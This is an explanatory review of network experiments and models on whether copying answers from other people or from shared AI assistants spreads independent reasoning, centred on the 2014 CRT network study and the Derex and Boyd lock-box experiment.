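# Shared AI assistants and independent human reasoning: what network experiments, AI trials and models show

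## Copying answers, learning to reason, and connectivity

People get many of their answers from other people, which psychologists call social learning. Increasingly, they also get them from AI assistants built on large language models. Both are easy ways to get a right answer, but they leave it unclear what the person asking has learned. Suppose twenty people sit at separate screens with the same puzzle. One of them solves it, and the other nineteen see her answer and change theirs to match, so all twenty are now right. Then they get a new puzzle and can't see each other's answers. Can the nineteen who copied her solve it on their own?

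The solver can probably repeat what she did. It is harder to tell which of the nineteen learned to do the same, because their scores on the old puzzle are identical. Some may have worked out why her answer was right and how to reach it, while others may have typed it in because it looked better than their own. An AI assistant could fill the solver's role for a few million people. If they all take correct answers from that one source, do they keep the ability to produce such answers themselves, and does it help if they consult several sources instead?

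### A puzzle with a tempting wrong answer

The kind of puzzle matters a lot. *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) introduced the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), a set of three puzzles that researchers have used ever since. Each has an obvious but wrong answer. In the best known, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

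Most people think of 10 cents. But if the ball costs 10 cents, the bat, at a dollar more, costs $1.10, and the total is $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05 and the total $1.10. In algebra, with x as the price of the ball in dollars, x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10, so x = 0.05, but adding the two prices is enough to catch the mistake. According to the paper *Conflict Detection and Logical Complexity*, people may make this mistake because $1.10 splits so naturally into a dollar and ten cents that the split feels like the solution.

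The other two items also have tempting wrong answers. In one, five machines make five widgets in five minutes, and the task is to work out how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets. The correct answer is five minutes, because each machine takes five minutes to make one widget, but the tempting answer is 100 minutes. In the other, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48, and the task is to work out when it covered half the lake. The correct answer is day 47, one doubling earlier, but the tempting answer is day 24.

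Analytical reasoning here means slow, deliberate thinking that checks a first intuition and corrects it when it is wrong. Frederick contrasts it with the fast thinking that lets a student recognise the maths teacher at the classroom door. Finding the square root of 19,163 is hard but doesn't test analytical reasoning in this sense, because hardly anyone has an intuition about the answer. The bat-and-ball puzzle does test it, because it prompts an intuitive but wrong answer of 10 cents. Frederick notes that people who got it right had often written 10 cents first and crossed it out, never the reverse. Noticing the error seems to be most of the task, since nearly everyone who avoided 10 cents arrived at the correct answer, 5 cents.

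The test requires some facility with numbers as well as reflection, so a wrong answer may come from poor arithmetic. The puzzles are also famous. As with the nineteen, a correct answer doesn't show that someone reasoned, because a person who remembers "5 cents" from a magazine scores the same as someone who has just worked it out.

### What the copier takes away

A person who sees "5 cents" on someone else's screen may learn only the number, which doesn't help with any other question. A more attentive person might work out the method, which is to subtract the difference from the total and halve what remains. That method also solves another of Frederick's puzzles, in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. Taking 13 from 37 leaves 24, so the bagel costs 12 cents and the banana 25.

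The habit of suspecting that an easy answer needs checking would help people with the lily pads problem, but the method does not. They hardly need that habit for the banana and bagel problem, because no wrong answer springs to mind and they just start calculating. Frederick reports that people do much better on it than on the bat and ball problem. A next puzzle with the same arithmetic shows whether people picked up a method, but an experimenter who wants to know whether they have become more reflective needs one with different arithmetic and a new trap.

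*Analytical reasoning task reveals limits of social learning in networks* (Rahwan, Krasnoshtan and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes two things that might spread through a group: correct answers without the reasoning behind them (output contagion), and the habit of reasoning analytically (process contagion). Output contagion improves people's answers to the current question while they can see others' answers. Only process contagion should also improve their first, independent attempt at a new question.

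*Learner-driven innovation in the stone tool technology of early Homo sapiens* draws a similar distinction in tool-making between process copying, where the learner reproduces the procedure, and product copying, where the learner reaches the same end by other means. An apprentice can watch a stone-knapper's blows, but someone who sees only the answer "5 cents" must reconstruct the reasoning or go without it.

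An AI assistant falls somewhere in between. It can give only the answer, but it can also explain the steps, and Frederick chose puzzles whose solutions people easily understand once someone explains them. Users may therefore see the method along with the answer, but only an experiment can show whether they read it and still remember it a week later.

### Ties, paths and clusters

Who can copy from whom depends on the network. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026), a review of research on groups that mix people and AI systems, defines the usual terms. A network consists of nodes, which here are people or AI systems, and ties (also called "edges") that carry information between them. A hub is a node with far more ties than most. The path length between two nodes is the number of ties on the shortest route between them. Clustering is the degree to which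 a person's contacts are also in contact with one another.

A network of six people is enough to show how copying answers, learning to reason and connectivity differ. Ana, Ben and Chloe all know each other, as do Dan, Eve and Finn. The only tie between the two groups is between Chloe and Dan, making seven ties in all. Suppose that in every round each person sees their contacts' answers from the previous round. If Finn solves a puzzle, Dan and Eve can have the answer after one round, Chloe after two, and Ana and Ben after three.

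Clustering in this group is high. Ana's two contacts, Ben and Chloe, know each other, so she scores 1. Chloe's three contacts form three pairs, and only Ana and Ben know each other, so she scores one third. The average over all six people is 0.78.

If the same six people sit in a ring, in the order just given, with ties between neighbours and one tie across the middle between Ana and Dan, there are again seven ties. Two people again have three contacts and four have two, and Finn's answer still needs three rounds to reach the last person. But no two of any person's contacts know each other, so clustering drops to zero.

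| Six nodes arranged as | Ties | Average path length | Average clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two trios with one tie between them | 7 | 1.80 | 0.78 |
| A ring with one tie across | 7 | 1.67 | 0 |
| Everyone in contact with everyone | 15 | 1.00 | 1 |
| One hub with five others around it | 5 | 1.67 | 0 |

(A node with a single contact counts as zero for clustering.)

Connectivity means how many sources each person can see and how few steps separate any two people. It is different from clustering. In the table, the trios and the ring have nearly the same connectivity but very different clustering, so one should not infer either from the other. Both are at their maximum when everyone is in contact with everyone. Researchers measure connectivity in more than one way. Rahwan and colleagues, for example, scored each person by closeness, which depends on the distance to all the others in the network.

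Adding ties to a sparse group shortens the paths and eventually raises clustering too, so readers of these experiments may not know which of the two changed the group's behaviour. An experimenter can change one without changing the other much. LibreTexts' *Watts and Strogatz*, a textbook chapter, describes the standard method, which starts from a regular network with high clustering and long paths and replaces a few ties with random ones. The paths become short while clustering stays high, as in ordinary social networks.

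Clustering can also weaken agreement as evidence that an answer is right. When Ana hears the same answer from Ben and Chloe in her trio, Ben may have copied it from Chloe. In the ring, she hears from Ben and Finn, who are not in contact. Their agreement is somewhat better evidence because neither has copied directly from the other, though they may still share a more distant source.

### One assistant for everyone

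The last row of the table is a star, in which a single hub is tied to every other node and the other nodes have no ties to each other. It is also the simplest picture of a shared AI assistant. If the twenty people at their screens could no longer see each other and all used the same assistant, the network would have twenty ties. Each person would be one step from the assistant and two steps from every other person. With n people, the average path length is 2n/(n + 1), which is about 1.9 for twenty and stays below 2 however many people join, whereas paths in a ring lengthen as the group grows. Even in a star that serves a whole country, everyone is one step from the hub's answer, whether it is right or wrong.

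Human groups also have hubs, such as the colleague everybody asks. Hemmatian and colleagues argue that human and AI hubs are not interchangeable. A human hub slows the flow of information, because one person can only talk to so many others, but brings accountability and can notice what looks odd. An AI hub is faster and handles more information, and its operator can copy it at will. The researchers conjecture that on hard problems an AI hub pushes a group into agreeing too early unless someone deliberately diversifies it.

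A star diagram also doesn't show which way information flows. A colleague whom everybody asks can learn from one visitor and tell the next, but an assistant mostly sends answers outward. If one user finds an error in its reply, the next user will usually get the same error. Information from users does reach assistants more slowly, through training. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, point out that developers train new models on what people write and do, and that current models increasingly shape both. Some systems, called aggregators, are built specifically to combine many people's beliefs or findings and show the result back to them.

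Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno warn of a "monoculture of advice", in which people's decisions resemble one another because their advice did, but they treat it as a possibility that depends on measurable conditions. The star describes real use best when there are few providers, when different models give similar outputs, and when people act on what they read. It fits less well when assistants tailor their replies to the user, or when people bring different questions and contexts to them. How people use the replies also matters. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno use "delegation" only for cases where someone bases a consequential decision on an AI's answer with little checking or thought of their own, so asking for background information need not count. They say the evidence does not yet show how common delegation is.

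Users also talk to each other, and any two who do form a triangle with the assistant they share. When they agree, each may be hearing the assistant twice. People can also use different assistants, which replaces the single hub with several. These assistants are separate sources only to the extent that they go wrong on different questions. If their errors are correlated, meaning that they tend to fail on the same questions, three assistants in agreement may be little better than one.

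### Five outcomes to keep apart

Whether a shared source makes people better or worse at thinking is too coarse a question to answer. One could measure at least five things in the twenty people, and studies seldom cover all of them at once.

- Correct answers now: how many of the twenty are right while they can see the answer or ask the assistant.
- Effort: how long they spend, how much they try out, whether they check. *Social information can potentiate understanding despite inhibiting cognitive effort* gives the evolutionary reason to expect less of it. Knowledge that generalises is costly, because the learner has to form hypotheses and test them, and a copier can skip all that.
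- Unaided performance later: how they do when the source is gone. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, reserve the word "learning" for what people retain in the long term or can transfer to new tasks, and call what one measures during training "performance". High marks with an assistant open are performance in their sense.
- Variety of ideas: how much the twenty differ from one another. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, count differences of language, perspective and reasoning, and hold that creativity and collective intelligence depend on them. For the bat and the ball, variety in the answers is just error, though variety in the methods might still be useful. It matters more where nobody knows the best answer yet.
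- Shared knowledge: the stock of findings that anyone can draw on, including people who did not produce them. In the University of Oregon's *Oregon study* (2014), a press release, the psychologist Azim Shariff argued that if everybody imitates and nobody works things out, no new knowledge appears. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) makes a related argument about upkeep: as people come to know less about a field, they also do less to refine what is known in it.

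A gain in one of these may come with a loss in another because copying saves people the work of finding an answer, and that work is how they build skill, find different ideas and add to what others can use. The size of the loss depends on what they would have done without copying. Someone who would have written "10 cents" and moved on gives up no reasoning by copying "5 cents". If the solver had copied too, she would have given up a good deal of reasoning, and the other nineteen, with no one else to copy from, might have stayed wrong.

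## The 2014 network experiment: answers spread, analytical reasoning did not

In 2014, Iyad Rahwan and Dmytro Krasnoshtan, computing researchers at the Masdar Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the psychologists Azim Shariff and Jean-François Bonnefon published a test of whether people who see better answers than their own also pick up the reasoning behind them. They ran five sessions of twenty people each at the University of Oregon. Participants were just under 20 years old on average.

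Each participant sat at a computer, and the researchers randomly assigned them to a node in a network. The node determined whose answers the participant saw on screen, so a participant's "neighbours" could be anywhere in the room. Participants saw nobody else's answers in the first session, the baseline, and everybody's in the second. The third session used a random network, which connects pairs of people at random, the fourth used a network with hubs, and the fifth used a highly clustered network.

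Participants answered each of the three CRT puzzles (lily pads, widgets, bat and ball) five times. On the first trial they answered alone. On trials two to five they could see what their neighbours had entered on earlier trials, but nobody told them which answers were right. They earned money for each correct answer on every trial.

The full experiment had seven questions, three of them CRT puzzles. According to *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* (Girard, Pavlov and Wilson, 2016), a manuscript about a similar experiment, the other four came from the Berlin Numeracy Test, a short test of skill with numbers. Rahwan and colleagues found those four either too easy or too hard for comparing the networks, and reported in detail only on the CRT puzzles.

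### How the design separates answers from reasoning

In this design, output contagion should improve answers between the first and fifth trials of a puzzle, while process contagion should improve first attempts from one puzzle to the next. The three puzzles differ in both their arithmetic and their trap, so better first attempts would suggest that participants were reflecting rather than reusing a trick they remembered.

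The table below shows the possible patterns, using invented numbers. Each cell gives how many of twenty people answer correctly on the first and fifth trials.

| | First puzzle | Second puzzle | Third puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing spreads | 6, then 7 | 6, then 7 | 6, then 7 |
| Only answers spread | 6, then 16 | 6, then 16 | 6, then 16 |
| Reasoning spreads too | 6, then 16 | 11, then 18 | 15, then 19 |

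Real puzzles differ in difficulty, and people may improve simply because they have more time. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017) found such improvement in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, when they gave students in Lyon the bat-and-ball puzzle and collected an answer roughly every minute. Before any student had looked at anyone else's sheet, the odds of a right answer rose by 40 to 50 per cent per minute. Improvement inside a network is therefore weak evidence that the network helped, unless one subtracts the improvement that unconnected people make, which the baseline session measures.

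Rahwan and colleagues did the subtraction with logistic regression, a standard model for outcomes that are either right or wrong. In simplified form, the model for process contagion is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × question + c × network + d × (question × network)

where p is the chance that a person's first-trial answer is correct, "question" is the puzzle's place in the sequence, and "network" is 1 for people in the network under test and 0 for people in the baseline. The coefficient b captures any change from puzzle to puzzle that both groups share, and c any difference between the groups that was there from the start. What matters is d, the interaction. A positive d means that first attempts improved more in the network than in the baseline. The model for output contagion has the same shape, with the trial (first or last) in place of the question.

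### Gains within each puzzle, none between puzzles

Answers spread in three of the four networks. In the fully connected, random and hub-based sessions, people improved more from the first trial to the last than the baseline group, who saw nobody else's answers. People in the clustered session improved no more than the baseline group.

Analytical reasoning did not spread in any of the four networks. Rahwan and colleagues found no significant interaction between question and network for any of them (all z below 1.05, all p above .28), and first attempts never improved significantly from one puzzle to the next. Participants who had just seen their neighbours change "24" to "47", and had often made the same change themselves, relied on their first intuition again on the next puzzle.

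The screen gave no hint of who was right, so the correct answers presumably spread because many participants checked them. They could add "5 cents" to $1.05 and notice that the total was right, which takes some analytical reasoning, although much less than finding the answer unprompted. If they had simply followed the majority, the wrong answer would have spread, because most people's initial answers were the intuitive ones. Rahwan and colleagues also say that people recognised the correct answer before adopting it. So participants could evidently check a better answer when someone else supplied it, but they didn't start checking their own.

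Rahwan and colleagues suggest that the network in the clustered session was too poorly connected for correct answers to spread. To test this, they compared the closeness score of each of the eighty people in the four networks with the share of puzzles that person got right on the last trial. The correlation was .38, so closeness would account for about 14 per cent of the variation in final scores (.38 squared). The reported p value of below .0001 should be nearer .0005, but the correlation is still clearly different from zero if the eighty people count as independent cases.

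They hardly do, since the experiment was designed to let them influence one another. Also, everyone in the fully connected network is one step from everyone else, so all twenty people have the same closeness score, and that session can contribute to the correlation only by scoring higher or lower than the others as a group. Some of the .38 may therefore reflect differences between the four sessions rather than an advantage of better-placed people over others in the same session.

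The clustered session may also have started, by chance, with too few correct answers, since an answer can only spread if somebody has it. In one of the groups that Claidière and colleagues later studied, nobody had found the answer by the time discussion began, and the group ended with a score of zero. With only one clustered session, we can't tell whether the network blocked correct answers or too few people had them to begin with. The result also doesn't mean that clustering is bad for groups in general. In later experiments where people had to gather clues, those in dense clusters found more facts but came up with fewer theories.

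### From "no better" to "worse"

The University of Oregon's publicity claimed more than the data showed. One news item was titled *UO study says networking cuts down on thinking skills*, and *Brain Drain*, a University of Oregon magazine piece, said that repeatedly turning to one's networks "may stunt your analytical ability". A more academic version of the claim is that connectivity reduces people's ability to produce answers independently.

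The experiment did not find that connected people became less capable. If they had, first attempts in the networks would have fallen behind those in the baseline as the session went on, producing a negative d. There was no significant interaction in either direction. As far as the test could detect, connected people were about as well prepared for the next puzzle as unconnected ones. Rahwan described this accurately when he told Live Science that adopting good information from others "does not make us any more likely" to reach it independently. His other summary, that the process makes people look smarter without making them smarter, also fits the results. Neither remark implies that anyone became less capable.

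A decline in reasoning would also have been hard to detect in this experiment. *When Is Prosocial Behavior Intuitive?* (2026) uses a longer version of the CRT and notes that the longer test was designed to reduce the floor effects of the original three puzzles. A floor effect occurs when many people score at or near the bottom of a test, so their scores no longer distinguish them. People who get almost nothing right on their own have much more room to improve than to get worse. A decline would be easier to see in people who already reason well, on tasks they usually get right.

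Bonnefon worried about effects over a longer period than one afternoon. He gave the example of a person who watches someone solve a problem on YouTube, imitates the solution, never learns to generalise it and ends up dependent on the network. That may well happen, but observing it would require following people for weeks or months and comparing them with others who had no network to rely on.

### How much the missing improvement proves

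With twenty people per session, the experiment could have detected only a very large improvement, so a result of "no significant improvement" doesn't rule out a sizeable one. Suppose six of twenty people in the baseline solved the third puzzle on their first attempt, and twelve of twenty did in one of the networks. The number of independent solvers would have doubled, yet a simple chi-squared test gives a p of about .06, just above the usual threshold of .05. The interaction is probably even harder to detect, because it compares two changes, each with its own noise. Samples this small can't rule out a sizeable decline either.

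Consistent results from four networks are better evidence than a result from one. But all four networks were compared with the same twenty unconnected people, so if those twenty happened to do unusually well on the later puzzles, all four would look bad by comparison.

Rahwan and colleagues also ran only one session for each type of network, so differences between networks could be due to the particular people in them. Claidière and colleagues ran six groups under each of their two conditions, so they could use their statistical model to estimate how much groups differ for reasons unrelated to the condition. Rahwan and colleagues could not estimate this from one session per network. This limitation matters most for comparisons between networks, such as the claim that the clustered one was different. It matters less for the finding that reasoning did not spread, because that result was the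 same in every session.

With only three puzzles, a habit of reflection could show itself only on the second and third, and a person might need to be wrong five or six times before becoming suspicious. The CRT also depends on arithmetic. Rahwan and colleagues held that their puzzles needed no particular skill, but if some participants could not do the algebra, being more reflective would not have been enough for them to answer correctly. The puzzles are also famous, which is why *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026) calls for new items. A student who already knew the answer to the widget puzzle would have given the network a correct answer without any reasoning, and that student's correct first attempt would have had nothing to do with the neighbours.

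The first trial of each puzzle is also an imperfect measure of what people can do alone. Participants answered it alone but knew that they would see their neighbours' answers a moment later. They were paid for all five trials, so someone who typed the first number that came to mind and copied a correct answer from the second trial onwards lost at most a fifth of the money for that puzzle. Girard and colleagues guarded against this in their experiment by paying for only two answers per question, the first and one picked at random from the rest, which made the first answer worth about half the total. In the 2014 sessions, people may have done badly on the first trial because they could not reason their way to the answer or because they saw little reason to try.

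To separate these, an experimenter has to remove the network permanently, tell participants that it won't return, and then test them without it. Rahwan and colleagues did not include such a test. Derex and Boyd did in their lock-box experiment, *Social information can potentiate understanding despite inhibiting cognitive effort*, where copying lowered effort but could still help people learn a rule.

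### The "unreflective copying bias"

Rahwan and colleagues use the term "unreflective copying bias" for their finding that people copy the output of other people's reasoning but not the process, even when copying the process would take little effort and no technical skill. They think this bias needs explaining, because the participants would have earned more money if they had been more reflective.

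The researchers' explanation is that copying saves effort. Rahwan gave Live Science the example of a hunter who copies every feature of a good bow, including the colour of the paint, and gets a working bow without having to find out which features matter. But such a learner doesn't understand what makes the behaviour work, and is therefore bad at choosing what to copy. On this account, the participants took the number from the screen because that is what copying normally delivers, and they missed the reasoning that would have helped them with the next puzzle.

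The researchers saw some benefit in this. In the conclusion of their article, which the University of Oregon quotes, they write that social learning fixes the human preference for intuition "but only superficially", and that it helps society to thrive despite that preference. If one person in twenty reasons through a question and the other nineteen recognise a good answer when they see it, all twenty benefit.

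Calling it a bias is more debatable. A bias suggests that participants could have copied their neighbours' reasoning but copied the answers instead, and the screen showed only answers, such as "47", with no explanation. To pick up the reasoning, they would have had to infer from surprising numbers that their neighbours were thinking harder, and then decide to do the same. That is a lot to infer from two or three puzzles. The results are consistent with a bias, but they are equally consistent with participants copying only answers because they were shown nothing else.

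### The priming studies

Rahwan and colleagues replied to this by citing other people's experiments. They called the failure "striking" because much weaker hints seemed to be enough to make people think analytically. Participants in a study by Gervais and Norenzayan looked at pictures of Rodin's sculpture *The Thinker*, and those in a study by Alter and colleagues read the questions in a hard-to-read font. If a picture of a statue can make people reflect, then repeatedly seeing that their first answer was wrong certainly ought to.

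This comparison has not held up well. The original statue experiment had 57 participants, and those who saw *The Thinker* reported less belief in God, by 0.59 standard deviations. Gervais and Norenzayan took this as an effect of analytical thinking. Sanchez, Sundermeier and colleagues (2017), in *Direct replication of Gervais & Norenzayan (2012)*, repeated the experiment with the original materials, a preregistered plan and 941 participants. They found a difference of 0.07 standard deviations in the opposite direction, and the margin of error included zero. The same participants did show a well-established effect in a separate task, so their carelessness is unlikely to explain the failed replication.

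Belief in God is very different from CRT puzzles, but Sanchez and colleagues also cite two large studies that used the CRT itself. In one, with 247 people, the statue made almost no difference to scores (−0.04 standard deviations). In the other, with 7,367 people, hard-to-read text made even less difference (−0.01). So both hints, which were supposed to be stronger than they looked, seem to have no effect on the test that Rahwan and colleagues used.

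*Reflective thinking predicts disbelief in God across 19 countries* used the CRT itself as the prime, which makes its result more comparable to the network experiment. In a large sample, it found no evidence that working through the puzzles makes people temporarily more reflective, at least as measured by their answers about God, and it concludes that subtle hints rarely induce reflection. Sanchez and colleagues do mention a successful replication, with Turkish students, of another of the Gervais and Norenzayan experiments, but we can no longer safely assume that analytical thinking is easy to trigger.

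Without that assumption, the 2014 result is more believable and less surprising. If pictures, fonts and the puzzles themselves don't make people more reflective, we would expect that seeing a neighbour's answer of "47" wouldn't either. There is then less need to explain the result by a special bias in how people copy. Reflection may be hard to induce by any brief, indirect means, whether or not copying is involved.

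### Later experiments with silent and talking groups

Two later experiments, by Claidière and colleagues and by Girard and colleagues, re-examined how correct answers to such puzzles spread through a group, and their results complicate the 2014 experiment's account. Both focused on improvement within a puzzle, so neither is a replication of the finding that reasoning does not carry over to the next one.

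Claidière and colleagues divided 226 first-year students into twelve groups of 11 to 25. The students first answered on their own for five rounds. Then six groups could talk to the people sitting around them, while the other six could only look at their neighbours' answer sheets in silence. Besides the bat and ball problem, the researchers used a puzzle about three people. Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at John, who is not married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes either way: if Linda is married, she is looking at John, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people say you can't tell without knowing whether Linda is married.

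In the groups that talked, the odds of a correct answer multiplied by about two and a half every minute on both puzzles. The correct answer spread even when few students started with it, such as 2 out of 14 or 3 out of 24, and when most of those who disagreed were very sure of themselves. In the silent groups, success on the bat-and-ball puzzle rose more slowly than it had while the students were working alone, and success on the other puzzle did not rise at all. Seeing other people's answers, which had helped in three of the four networks in 2014, did not seem to help here.

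The difference may come from the set-up. The Lyon students were told to reach a consensus, so a silent student had a reason to write 10 cents when most of the others had, whereas Rahwan and colleagues paid people for correct answers. The seating may also have mattered. A student in the middle of the room has eight neighbours, and 12 of the 28 pairs among those neighbours also sit next to each other, so the classroom is a fairly clustered network. The clustered session was the one that failed in 2014. These are guesses, because the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered.

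Girard and colleagues paid participants, did not let them talk, and gave them ten attempts at each of five questions, including the widget puzzle. Participants saw how their neighbours' answers were distributed and could choose the right answer, a wrong one or "I am not sure". A right answer earned 10 tokens, "I am not sure" earned 6 and a wrong answer earned nothing, so it made sense to commit to an answer only if one was more than 60 per cent confident. Averaged over the five questions, people who began with the right answer stayed right about 90 per cent of the time. About half of those who began unsure were right at the end, compared with only about a quarter of those who began with a wrong answer.

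CRT questions are designed to elicit wrong answers that people see no reason to doubt. Girard and colleagues found that a group's performance depended heavily on how "tricky" the question was, meaning how many people got it wrong at the first attempt instead of admitting doubt. On tricky questions, social influence could make performance worse. Their participants chose from a menu, though, and people may learn less from seeing others pick an option they have already rejected than from seeing a number that had never occurred to them. Even so, the easy spread of right answers in 2014 seems to depend on certain conditions.

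Unlike seeing someone's answer, talking to them transmits reasons, and Claidière and colleagues went on to test whether reasons can also be passed on without conversation. They recruited 423 people online and arranged them in chains of eight generations. From the second generation on, each person answered the puzzle about Linda, read a correct answer with a written argument for it, and then gave a new answer and argument. The researchers passed one of these arguments, always from someone whose first answer was wrong, to the next generation. Among people who started out wrong, the share who switched to the correct answer and gave a complete argument for it did not decline along the chain. Many of them reworded the argument, and some made it clearer and more detailed than the version they had read, which suggests that they understood it and were not reciting it.

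A single written argument, with no chance to ask questions, was therefore enough to pass on the reasoning behind one puzzle, provided the argument was good. In a follow-up with 295 people, complete arguments changed the minds of about half of those who had started with the intuitive wrong answer, while incomplete ones changed only 22 per cent. These written arguments are closer to an AI assistant's explanation of its answer than anything that appeared on the screens in Oregon. But everyone in the chains worked on the same puzzle about Linda. Nobody then gave them the bat-and-ball problem to see whether people who had learned to distrust one easy answer would also question the easy answer of 10 cents.

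## The lock-box experiment: copying lowers effort but can still teach a rule

In *Social information can potentiate understanding despite inhibiting cognitive effort* (2018), Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd, who study how human culture evolves, asked 176 students at Arizona State University to open a series of locked boxes on a computer screen. The same hidden rule governed every box, so each correct answer, even a copied one, was a clue to the rule and could help with later boxes. In the Oregon sessions, by contrast, the answer to one puzzle was useless for the next.

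### Four keys and a hidden rule

Each box came with four keys, which the player had to drop into four slots. Only one of the 24 possible orders opened the box. The box displayed a square made of four coloured triangles (left, top, right and bottom), and each key was a similar square, coloured differently. Under the easy rule, the left triangle of the first key had to match the left triangle on the box, the top triangle of the second key had to match the top one on the box, and so on clockwise. The hard rule used the triangles in the order top, right, left, bottom, which follows no obvious path. The rule stayed the same as the colours changed from box to box, and the players knew that a stable rule existed.

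Players had 40 trials of 30 seconds each and earned 50 cents for every box they opened. They got the same box on each trial until they opened it, and then got a new one. Eighty students worked alone and 96 worked in groups of four, without talking or taking notes.

Group members saw only each other's successes, and only for boxes they had not yet opened themselves. If one member opened box 1 on trial 3, the other three saw the solution beside box 1 on trial 4. They could enter it, collect their 50 cents and move on to box 2. They used up a trial by doing so and learned nothing new, because they already knew the solution worked. Derex and Boyd chose this arrangement so that group members would get no more feedback on their own ideas than lone players did.

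The solutions stopped appearing after trial 30, and everyone worked alone for the last ten trials. Derex and Boyd did not tell players that the help would end, so some may have spent the first unaided trials waiting for a solution. By the start of trial 40, players had gone nine trials without one.

### With the easy rule, most of the lead disappeared

| Easy rule | Alone | In a group |
|---|---|---|
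| Chance of opening the box at trial 30 | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| Chance of opening the box at trial 40, unaided | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Chance of stating the rule correctly afterwards | 0.40 | 0.54 |

(Estimates from Derex and Boyd's statistical models.)

Copying explains the 0.99. Once one member of a group knew the rule, that person opened a box on every trial. The other three followed one box behind with each solution on their screens, so they looked like experts whether or not they understood why the solutions worked.

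Without help, group members were still slightly ahead, but not reliably. On trial 40, the estimate of their odds ranges from about 0.8 to 4.8 times those of lone players, so the data are compatible with either a small disadvantage or a large benefit. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes a similar pattern with an AI assistant and a board game. People with the assistant finished the assisted round with 27.3 discs on average, against 21.5 for people without it, but in unassisted rounds they led by a quarter of a disc, which could easily be chance.

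The group members had seen many more solutions, so ending up level means they learned less from each one. They opened an average of 18 boxes in the first 30 trials, but only about half of the members could state the rule at the end.

### How many successes it took to learn the rule

To measure the difference, Derex and Boyd estimated when each lone player worked out the rule. Everyone who opened three boxes in a row could later state the rule, so they dated the discovery to the second box of such a streak. This doesn't work once someone in a group knows the rule, because then everyone has a streak. So for groups, they used only the period before the first member discovered the rule, when solutions arrived irregularly and all four members were still searching.

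| Successful combinations so far | Chance of inferring the rule, alone | Chance of inferring the rule, in a group still searching |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.16 |

Lone players needed three successful combinations to have a better than even chance of finding the rule, and group members who were still searching needed seven. The 29 followers, who received a constant supply of solutions because someone else in their group had found the rule first, needed 23. Each follower opened between 10 and 27 boxes during the first 30 trials, and 38 per cent of them stated the rule correctly at the end.

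The comparison between three and seven is more reliable than the one between seven and 23, because three and seven come from the same model. That model estimates how likely someone who doesn't yet know the rule is to learn it from each new success. The figure of 23 comes from a separate model of what the followers wrote after the game.

Derex and Boyd conclude that people who can copy put less effort into working out what the solutions have in common. They infer this from how much evidence people needed and didn't measure effort directly, so other explanations are possible. A lone player who opens a box on the tenth attempt has had about five minutes to study its colours, whereas someone who copies the solution may have had 30 seconds. The lone player may also have been testing an idea, which the success then confirms. For either reason, the lone player could learn more from a success than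 the copier does, even if both tried equally hard.

Derex and Boyd considered another explanation, that followers learned slowly because they hardly ever failed, and failures help people rule out wrong ideas. They replied that they had designed the boxes so that a wrong rule would not fit several successes in a row, and that followers who had opened more boxes were more likely to know the rule. The second point is weaker because the interval estimate for this trend just includes zero.

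Whatever the cause, followers had little reason to work harder. While they were receiving solutions, copying earned them 50 cents per trial, the same as they would have earned by knowing the rule, and they didn't know the solutions would stop. People with a reliable assistant are in much the same position on any task where they expect to keep having access to it.

### With the hard rule, group members stayed ahead

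Only 3 of the 40 people who worked alone on the hard rule discovered it, compared with about a third of the group members. At trial 40, ten trials after the help had ended, group members' odds of opening the box were about four times those of lone players.

Derex and Boyd's explanation is that most lone players never had enough successes to learn from. Under the hard rule, 11 of the 40 never opened a box, compared with six of 40 under the easy rule. One participant, asked about the hard rule, answered, "There was no successful combination."

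To estimate how much a group helps at this stage, suppose players guess blindly but never repeat an order that has failed. A lone player then needs 12.5 trials on average to open a box. When four people start on the same box, the first succeeds after 5.3 trials on average (the sum of (j/24)⁴ for j from 1 to 24), and the others have the solution one trial later. In 30 trials, the lone player would open two or three boxes and the group five or six. Real players had to remember their failed attempts without notes, so they were probably slower.

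In the eight groups that found the hard rule, the first person to learn it had already seen other members' solutions. That fits the explanation, but it is weak evidence, since someone with three partners could hardly avoid seeing one. The other six groups never found the rule, so their members had no expert to follow. If about 18 people learned the rule and eight of them were the first in their group, then roughly ten of the 24 followers in the successful groups learned it too, which is close to the 38 per cent under the easy rule. Followers therefore seem to have been no better at learning from others' solutions when the rule was hard. Group members did better than people working alone because the latter did so much worse under the hard rule than under the easy one.

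The lead is less certain than the published intervals suggest. The statistical model in the lock-box paper's supplement treats the 56 group members as independent, but whether one person learned the rule depended partly on whether a partner had found it. If outcomes within a group were correlated at 0.3, which is plausible given that six groups learned nothing, the intervals would be about 40 per cent wider, and their lower ends would be close to zero both for opening the box at trial 40 and for stating the rule.

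The scoring of the written rules was also generous. For the hard rule, Derex and Boyd accepted a statement that gives the order as top, right, bottom, left, which swaps the last two triangles. This probably matters little, because they coded the statements without knowing who had worked in a group, and the success rates at trial 40 follow the same pattern.

### When a copied answer can teach

The lock-box result is consistent with Rahwan and colleagues' finding that only answers spread. Knowing the answer "five cents" doesn't help anyone solve the lily-pad problem, but anyone who compares the colours can work out from the order that opens one box how to open all the others. The students in Arizona could pick up a method for one kind of problem, but nobody tested whether it made them more reflective about anything else.

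They also had more information than the students in Oregon, who got only three puzzles and no hint that the puzzles had anything in common. Group members who were still searching knew that a rule existed and needed about seven examples of it.

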